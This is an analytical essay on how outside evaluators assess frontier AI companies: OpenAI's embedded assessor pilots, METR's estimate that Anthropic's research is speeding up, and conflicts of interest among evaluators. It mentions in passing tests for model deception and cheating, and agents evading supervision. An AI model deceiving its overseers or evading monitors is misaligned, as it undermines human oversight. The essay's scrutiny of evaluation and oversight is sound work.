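Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its assessment in unusual detail. Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. It says its access goes beyond what external evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce can ask for more than the contract lists, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

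The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. A main argument for embedding was that some of the worst risks come from models a company uses before it releases them, or never releases. If Transluce examined one of these models and found something alarming, it couldn't tell the public. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them, but that committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

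Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not publish the account, but it could say that it had asked for an attestation and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

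There is a sensible reason for a rule like this. Employees can be mistaken, and an evaluator who publishes office gossip as a finding will soon lose credibility. But the rule is most restrictive when there is no written record, which is when outsiders most need employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain its conditions and limitations as an essential part of the agreement. That right gives OpenAI more to lose by refusing, provided that readers notice the refusals.

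A company also has some influence through the timing of publication. OpenAI asks outside assessors for time to fix findings before publication, according to the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is ordinary practice for security holes, since publishing early would help attackers. A delay makes less sense for a finding about the past, such as the company ignoring a warning in March, because the company can't fix that.

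### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, there could be less time to notice and correct a dangerous fault.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It therefore began before Amodei's pledge and only partly tests the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis.

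In the spring, METR had reviewed Anthropic's argument about the same risk. Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR (2026) pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it, and that this could be dangerous too. It recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that might give earlier warning.

In the autumn, METR could examine such evidence itself. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so models that Anthropic never released could be placed on the same timeline as those it did. METR did not use the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports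 that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for this number runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

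METR also asked Anthropic staff what they had noticed. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

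METR gave the polls little weight, and a 12-fold gain for one person may not do much for the company. For example, if a project takes five days of coding and five days of waiting for a training run, making the coding 12 times faster cuts the total from ten days to about five and a half, so the project finishes less than twice as fast.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving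 its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

An outsider could have graphed Anthropic's released models, but could not have reached all of these conclusions. With only the public models, a sceptic could explain the recent scores as a single jump. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. Ruling out training compute as the explanation also required figures that companies keep secret. The evidence seems to have changed some assessors' minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

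### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

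METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's doubt. That doubt mattered because Anthropic has set thresholds for how much AI may speed up research before the company must respond. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whose METR colleagues did the investigation, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

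An outside reader of the public report could not have found this discrepancy. It also shows the value of embedding assessors better than a dramatic discovery would, because companies probably slant uncertain figures far more often than they hide disasters.

### What readers have to take on trust

The contract for this assessment let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, say where redactions mattered, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

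Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

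Anthropic's argument for the redactions is stronger here than it would be for most subjects, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, a public list of the methods that work best could speed it up further. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material was removed for each reason. Only METR and Anthropic know, and METR can't publish the evidence behind its conclusions.

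Some of the evidence about future progress is also missing. Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. An outside researcher can therefore check and dispute the estimate of past progress, but has to decide whether to trust METR about much of the outlook.

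There are some reasons to trust METR's estimate. METR published a wide range, reported that its team was not unanimous, and included results that weaken its headline. News coverage keeps less of this detail. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only "around twice as quickly". A second evaluator with the same access could be a better check than METR's candour, because readers would depend less on either team if both examined the secret evidence separately and agreed. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

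### Three dismissals and a disputed promise

On 9 October NPR reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Their concern is on record, but it doesn't establish why they lost their jobs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes OpenAI's defence of the programme but no explanation from the company for the dismissals, and it doesn't report that the three were fired for supporting outside evaluation. Whatever the reason, the dismissals removed someone who knew what outside investigators needed. Evaluators on a short visit depend on insiders to tell them which records exist.

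Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She also said that conversations with employees matter because they help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists.

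Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors and let them in voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of pledges that companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

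OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models.

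Even if all of that is true, the promise of employee-like access may still be unmet. An ordinary employee can have a serious conversation with a colleague without involving the company first, and Transluce, which signed one of the contracts, says its access isn't employee-like. OpenAI's best defence is that these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalised the details.

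### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei's essay cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic later compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. The comparison makes embedding sound familiar and tested. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

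The objection about authority is the most serious. In the United States, federal law lets examiners of national banks inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine a bank, order it to stop an unsafe practice, and remove its executives. A bank can complain about its examiners, but it can't send them away and remain a national bank.

METR can do none of this. Anthropic can refuse its requests for documents and continue practices that METR finds unsafe. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic and might worry customers and legislators. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep its promise, but the reason could weaken when it matters most, for example if a competitor were about to overtake the company and a damaging report were due.

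Legal power and a large staff make it much harder for a company to refuse to answer, but they don't guarantee that the people inside will find the problem. In 2012 the US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, more than ten times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. They didn't prevent the "London Whale" affair, in which the bank's traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had withheld information from the examiners and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs.

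METR tells the public more than a bank examiner does. Bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank generally can't publish its own, so depositors rarely learn what examiners thought until something has gone wrong. METR's main power is to publish, which is how people outside Anthropic know about the gap between the August estimates.

METR is therefore more like an invited inspector with a right to speak than a bank supervisor. Redactions hurt this kind of evaluator more than they would hurt a bank examiner, because an examiner can act on secret evidence through the regulator, while METR can only try to persuade people who haven't seen the evidence. Congress could get further, since it can force a company to hand over documents. Mowshowitz backs journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to read METR's unredacted report.

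## Where do conflicts of interest come from?

Readers who can't see METR's evidence about Anthropic have to decide whether to trust METR, so it matters who funds METR, whom its staff know, and what it would lose by falling out with Anthropic. The same is true when the assessor is a campaign group, an accountancy firm or a start-up.

A conflict of interest can affect an assessment's scope, method, or wording. The assessor may agree not to look at something, choose a test the product will probably pass, or describe a bad result gently. A narrowed scope is the hardest to notice, because readers see only the questions the assessor asked.

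### Fees and other services

The most familiar conflict of interest arises when the company being assessed pays the assessor. An assessor that wants next year's contract has a reason to accept a narrow scope, spend fewer days on testing, or call a serious failing "an area for improvement", even if the client doesn't ask for any of this.

In an illustrative case, a firm makes a profit of $600,000 a year from assessing one developer and hopes to keep the work for three more years, so it has $1.8 million at stake. A harsh finding would raise its chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $900,000. A soft finding avoids that loss, but has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed later, in which case the firm would lose $10 million in damages and other clients. The expected penalty for a soft finding is therefore $500,000, which leaves the firm $400,000 better off on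 average than if it were harsh.

In general, a soft finding pays when:

extra chance of losing the contract × profit at stake > chance of exposure × penalty

With these numbers, the incentive reverses once the chance of exposure passes 9 per cent. Other changes matter too:

| Change to the example | Expected cost of a harsh finding | Expected cost of a soft finding | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
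| None | $900,000 | $500,000 | Soft |
| The chance of exposure rises to 10 per cent | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | Harsh |
| A fixed contract makes dismissal harder, so a harsh finding adds only 20 points of risk | $360,000 | $500,000 | Harsh |
| The contract caps the firm's penalty at $4 million | $900,000 | $200,000 | Soft |
| The firm also earns $1.5 million a year from consulting for the developer, and would lose that too | $3,150,000 | $500,000 | Soft |

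The last row shows why other services can matter more than the assessment fee. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 31 per cent to cancel out the consulting income.

No real firm knows these numbers, and many assessors would report honestly even if it lost them money. But clients choose whom to hire, so firms that lean towards lenient findings may win more work even if nobody does this calculation. As with insurance, the penalty also gives a firm little reason to worry about rare catastrophes.

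Other services create a second problem because the assessor may end up checking its own work, even if no fees are involved. In 2023, METR introduced the idea of "responsible scaling policies", under which a company ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Many developers adopted policies built on this idea, and METR (2025) reported that it was still helping companies develop theirs. It now reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes under such a policy. METR has said that Anthropic applied the policy badly, but it might find it harder to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake.

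### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A conflict of interest can also arise when a company funds a test used to assess its own models. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the project. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about its role.

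In January 2025 Epoch explained that its contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. It admitted it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But a company with the answers could gain an advantage without training on them, for example by scoring ten versions of a model on the problems and announcing only the best result. Outsiders would have no way to tell. The secrecy made the problem worse, because for more than a month people had treated FrontierMath as a test that no AI company was involved in.

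Epoch then stated publicly that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and said it would withhold from OpenAI the solutions to a set of 50 problems. It also promised to tell contributors and the public about industry funding and data access in future. Epoch can use the 50 problems to check for an unfair advantage. If a model solved 60 per cent of the problems OpenAI had answers to and 40 per cent of an equally hard set whose answers OpenAI lacked, Epoch would have good reason to be suspicious.

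In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10 per cent. The result was awkward for OpenAI, Epoch's sponsor. It didn't contradict OpenAI's own score, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power.

Epoch says it relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and four earlier ones since March 2025, for a total of about $34.6 million. One of the earlier grants was $70,000 for work on FrontierMath. This funding means Epoch has less need of OpenAI's money. But Coefficient Giving's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have a financial history with Anthropic, whose models Epoch also scores.

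### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. All three also fund AI safety research, so evaluators often receive grants from investors in a company they evaluate.

Suppose a donor owns 0.5 per cent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a damning report lowers the company's value by 1 per cent. The donor loses $50 million, five times as much as a generous $10 million grant to the evaluator. Even if the donor never threatens anyone, the evaluator's director may wonder how the report will affect the grant's renewal.

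This is a weaker incentive than a client's fee because the donor usually doesn't choose the scope or see the draft, and because these donors give out of worry about AI. Tallinn has warned about catastrophic risks for years and is unlikely to want METR to bury evidence of one. A conflict is more likely to affect smaller questions, such as whether a report names the company or criticises its commercial conduct.

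Some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, which removes the personal gain but not the whole conflict. A foundation that holds shares in an AI company can give away more when the company does well, and the groups it supports may benefit.

METR is a useful case because it publishes more about its funding than most assessors do. It got its first institutional-scale funding through The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR's share was about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND.

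METR also lists money from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. Individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic, have also donated. Other funders include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This variety helps because METR could probably survive losing any one source.

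METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier forum post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company. As METR states it, the rule doesn't mention investors, so it would bar an Anthropic engineer with $200,000 of the company's shares but not an outside investor with $200 million.

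### Goodfire and its investors

An assessor's investors can tie it to a competitor of the company it assesses. In April 2025 Anthropic invested about $1 million in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. The investment was part of a $50 million round led by Menlo Ventures, also a major investor in Anthropic.

It isn't obvious which way this would bias Goodfire. Its investors might benefit if it embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival. But Goodfire has a working relationship with OpenAI that it presumably wants to keep, and it couldn't sell its services to many companies if they suspected it of helping their competitors. These opposing pressures don't neatly cancel out. Goodfire might be tempted to judge OpenAI's safety record leniently while also choosing research that would be useful to Anthropic.

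Anthropic's investment made up only 2 per cent of that round, so it probably has little influence by itself. Menlo matters more because it led the round, and lead investors usually get some say in how a start-up is run. OpenAI accepted the arrangement and is in a good position to protect itself, since it decides what Goodfire can see. The public has no such control, so anyone who reads a Goodfire finding about OpenAI should know who owns part of Goodfire.

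The rule against share ownership in Anthropic's criteria for evaluators wouldn't settle this kind of case. Here a company owns shares in the assessor, not the other way around, and that company isn't the one being assessed.

### Free use of models

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it calls its free use of their models "significant" and relies on it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several companies gave METR continuous free access even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them.

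Free use of a company's models could affect an evaluator's methods most. An evaluator might design a study around whichever model it can use for free, or drop an expensive test when its credits run out. A company can also cut off credits quietly, whereas it would have to explain removing an evaluator from its offices.

SE Gyges, the blogger who argued in September 2026 that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, thinks there is no real difference between cash and free model use. Gyges points out that companies sell model use for money, and estimates that METR's free use is worth millions of dollars. METR doesn't publish a total. The only large figure it has given is about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation, and Bot Mutiny reports only that METR also used free tokens (the units companies charge for) in its autumn assessment of Anthropic.

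Free use is a financial benefit, as Gyges says, but credits aren't quite like cash, because METR can't pay salaries with them. With its recent $71 million in commitments, METR could afford to buy much of what it now gets for free. That would make it more independent, but it would also send its donors' money to the companies it evaluates. It wouldn't help with unreleased models, which aren't for sale.

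### Dependence on future access

An assessor that takes no money still needs the company to let it back in. In the fee example, METR would have access to the next model at stake instead of profit. That access is valuable because without it METR would lose much of what distinguishes it from other research groups. METR would also lose a lot if it were caught, since an evaluator with no paying clients has little to offer except its credibility.

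This pressure may affect how assessors word their findings. For the summary of its pre-release tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR wrote a draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text that Anthropic published in the model's system card (METR, 2026). METR could have refused to approve it, but readers can't see the draft, so they don't know whether the wording was softened, for example from "probably" to "possibly".

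Comments from a company can also improve a report. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes to their review after feedback from Anthropic. METR handled its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research more convincingly. It published both the original and the updated version, each with an appendix describing the review process and the differences between the versions. Readers who suspect that Anthropic softened the review can compare the two.

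Brinsa writes that in the autumn assessment, METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Under this arrangement Anthropic can't dictate METR's conclusions, but METR's wish to be invited back could still influence them.

### Jobs, friends and families

People who can assess frontier models often used to work for the companies that build them. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. A former employee knows where problems tend to go unnoticed, but may also regard a bad habit as normal because everyone at the company had it. The conflict is greater if the person still owns shares in the company.

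A future job can be a bigger problem than a past one. Suppose an evaluator starts discussing a job with Anthropic halfway through assessing the company. The people who answer the evaluator's questions may soon be deciding whether to make an offer, so the evaluator might leave out a question that would annoy them or let a vague answer pass. Taking the evaluator off the project is the safest response, but in a team of three it could remove a third of the expertise. If the evaluator stays, readers need to know when the talks began and which parts of the report that person worked on, not just that "a team member had a potential conflict."

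A company could also hire an evaluator away from an assessor because they are good at finding the company's faults. The assessor then loses the person best able to do the next assessment, even if everyone acted honestly.

Friendships create conflicts of interest less directly than money does. Someone who shares an office or a house with a company's staff may give them the benefit of the doubt, or may hear their side of a story first and judge everything else against it. Gyges quotes a METR report disclosing that some METR staff had "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some of those employees.

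The best-known family tie involves Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. An assessor whose organisation has a Coefficient grant may therefore be assessing a company where the funder's former chief executive works and his wife is president. This doesn't mean that Karnofsky has any say in current grants.

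### Campaigners and sellers of safety products

Commitment to a cause can bias even an assessor who gets no benefit from any company. Researchers who joined METR because they fear that humans will lose control of AI may read ambiguous evidence as a warning, and they are unlikely to spend much time on whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly. Donors who share the concern may also be more eager to fund a group that finds something frightening.

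An assessor's fear of AI doesn't always offset leniency towards the companies, because a warning about AI can also make the company that built it look good. When METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, safety advocates could treat the estimate as an alarm, and an investor could treat it as good news about Anthropic. An assessor who strongly fears AI and has friends at Anthropic could publish that finding without upsetting those friends or playing down the danger.

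Campaign groups have a more obvious conflict of interest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants stricter rules for online platforms, and its own researchers decided which of ChatGPT's answers to supposed 13-year-olds were harmful. If such a group has 1,000 answers, of which 200 are plainly dangerous and 300 are debatable, it can report that 20 per cent or 50 per cent are harmful, depending on whether it counts the debatable ones. The higher figure will get more attention. The best protection for readers is access to the answers, so that they can judge them for themselves.

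Some campaign groups also have ties to companies. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, campaigns against building superintelligence and grades AI companies on safety. In the summer of 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. This looks less like favoritism given that outside experts set the grades and that a ban on superintelligence would hurt Anthropic badly. Common Sense Media, which rates the risks of AI products for families, announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024, which is relevant to parents comparing its ratings of ChatGPT and Gemini.

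Firms that sell safety products have a different incentive. They benefit most from finding a serious problem that their product can solve, since clients have nothing to buy if there is no problem and may give up if nobody can fix it. Apollo Research, for instance, is building monitoring products alongside its testing. If its testers found that a company's agents often evaded supervision, the company could buy better monitoring or give the agents fewer permissions. Apollo would earn money only from the first option, so its advice could be slanted even if the finding were accurate.

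AIUC, the audit and insurance company, has several potential conflicts of interest. Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and one of its founders was an early Anthropic employee. Another founder, Rajiv Dattani, used to be METR's chief operating officer. AIUC also benefits when customers treat its standard as important. The risk of insurance claims gives it some reason to be honest, but these potential conflicts still matter.

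### The case against METR and its peers

Gyges's article and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) make the most serious case that the leading non-profit evaluators are not independent. Gyges concentrates on METR. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman maps the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR.

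Gyges compares METR to an accountant. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and so would one whose boss had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks many METR staff would be disqualified by this standard. The comparison is roughly right, but the American rules for company auditors name spouses, live-in partners and certain relatives, not former partners or housemates. Those cases would depend on whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

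Gyges argues that money from Anthropic's investors reaches METR through Coefficient Giving. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had paid for. If so, and if the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it made up about 14 per cent of that total. Gyges suspects that everyone understood from the start that the money would reach METR, but admits this is unproven.

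Bak-Coleman argues that, across the field, wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has been an adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre and AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR, a separate organisation from Guidelight.

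Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the groups that inspected BP and Shell. Most people would probably laugh. The comparison isn't perfect, because Coefficient gets its money from people who invested in AI companies, not from the companies themselves. Most of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, which he co-founded, but this reduces METR's conflict of interest less than it first appears to, because METR has assessed Facebook's owner, Meta.

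Many of the individual claims hold up, though not all of them have the same support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| METR uses companies' models for free | METR confirms it, but hasn't published the total value |
| METR grew out of an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy | METR confirms that it began inside the Alignment Research Center, and Open Philanthropy announced grants to that centre |
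| METR received $10 million of Coefficient's money through RAND | METR confirms that it worked with RAND on the Audacious project. Its public list of funders includes neither RAND nor Coefficient, but the list isn't complete |
| METR employs people who held senior roles at Coefficient | True of Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI grants there |
| The Forum's members share people | Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce |

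The map isn't exhaustive, according to Bak-Coleman, who used AI extensively to make it and asks readers to report mistakes. Individual links are therefore worth checking before anyone relies on them. A link also shows little about the size of a tie. The same line could represent the $70,000 that Coefficient gave Epoch in March 2025 or the $22.7 million it gave in October 2026.

Bak-Coleman mentions the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) as an exception to the pattern among the Forum's members. CDT is an older digital rights advocacy group that has long accepted donations from technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. It has fewer ties to effective altruism (the movement behind much of the charitable money in AI safety) but more direct ties to the industry. A map of only the money linked to effective altruism would make CDT seem more independent than METR, which takes no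 donations from AI companies.

Gyges goes too far in calling METR complicit in a "malicious lie" for not correcting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. METR had said years earlier that its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude weren't audits, and that it hadn't meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. It could have repeated this in September 2026, but it hasn't been presenting itself as a regulator.

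### How METR answers, and how far the answer goes

METR says it tries to remove conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Under its conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, METR writes down the full details of any potential conflicts among the staff on an assessment and how those people contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

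This test is sensible, and stricter than asking whether staff feel biased, but it has two weaknesses. First, METR decides what a reasonable outsider would think, which is difficult for people who have spent years in the same small community. Second, the passage Bak-Coleman quotes is about staff. The test works well for an evaluator who is dating an engineer at Anthropic, but not for a donor who owns part of Anthropic, because that conflict affects everyone at METR equally, so METR can't solve it by moving someone to another project.

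METR has also criticised Anthropic's evidence and its public wording, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have done. But in both of its reviews of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic never had to choose between accepting METR's view and releasing a model. METR may well have been right both times, but the harder test will come when it thinks a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagrees.

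The other common reply to the critics is that the field is small. Someone who can tell whether a training run has gone wrong has probably worked at an AI company or studied with people who work at one. If METR excluded everyone with a former colleague at Anthropic, it might have nobody left who could understand Anthropic's records. Turning to universities wouldn't easily solve the problem, because many computer scientists there take industry money.

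The shortage of experts is a good reason to hire people with ties for work that takes rare expertise, such as reading training records, but supporters of this argument sometimes apply it too broadly. Checking whether a summary is fair to the evidence takes much less expertise, and a board member or editor from outside the field could do it. The shortage also doesn't explain why an evaluator needs money from a particular donor.

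Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without losing any experts, and the review would cost little compared with $71 million. METR would also no longer be the only judge of what a reasonable outsider would think. The accountants would need to look at donors as well as staff, and METR should choose a firm that isn't building a business around Claude.

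## Do conflicts of interest change what assessors find?

An assessor can have a reason to be lenient and still report honestly. To find out how often assessors are too lenient because of an incentive, a researcher needs to know what they should have reported and compare them with assessors who don't face it. The best study of this kind is about factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment the researchers ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

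### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and send their report to the plant and the regulator. A bad report can lead to a fine or closure.

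Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

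The sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system, which differed from the usual one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
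- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-tested some plants in the usual system, without telling the auditors. That made it possible to compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups:

| | Auditors reported | Re-tests found |
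|---|---|---|
| Usual system: readings within the legal limit | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed system: readings within the legal limit | 67% | 62% |
| Usual system: plants just under the limit for airborne particles | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system: plants just under the limit for airborne particles | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors wrongly passed about 29 per cent of readings. The reform cut that share by about 80 per cent. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but the engineers' did not, which suggests that auditors invented some readings. If plants had been aiming just under the limit to save money, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

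In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed rules. This is strong evidence that the arrangement itself changed what auditors reported, and that the difference was not just due to the more honest auditors that the reformed system might have attracted by paying better.

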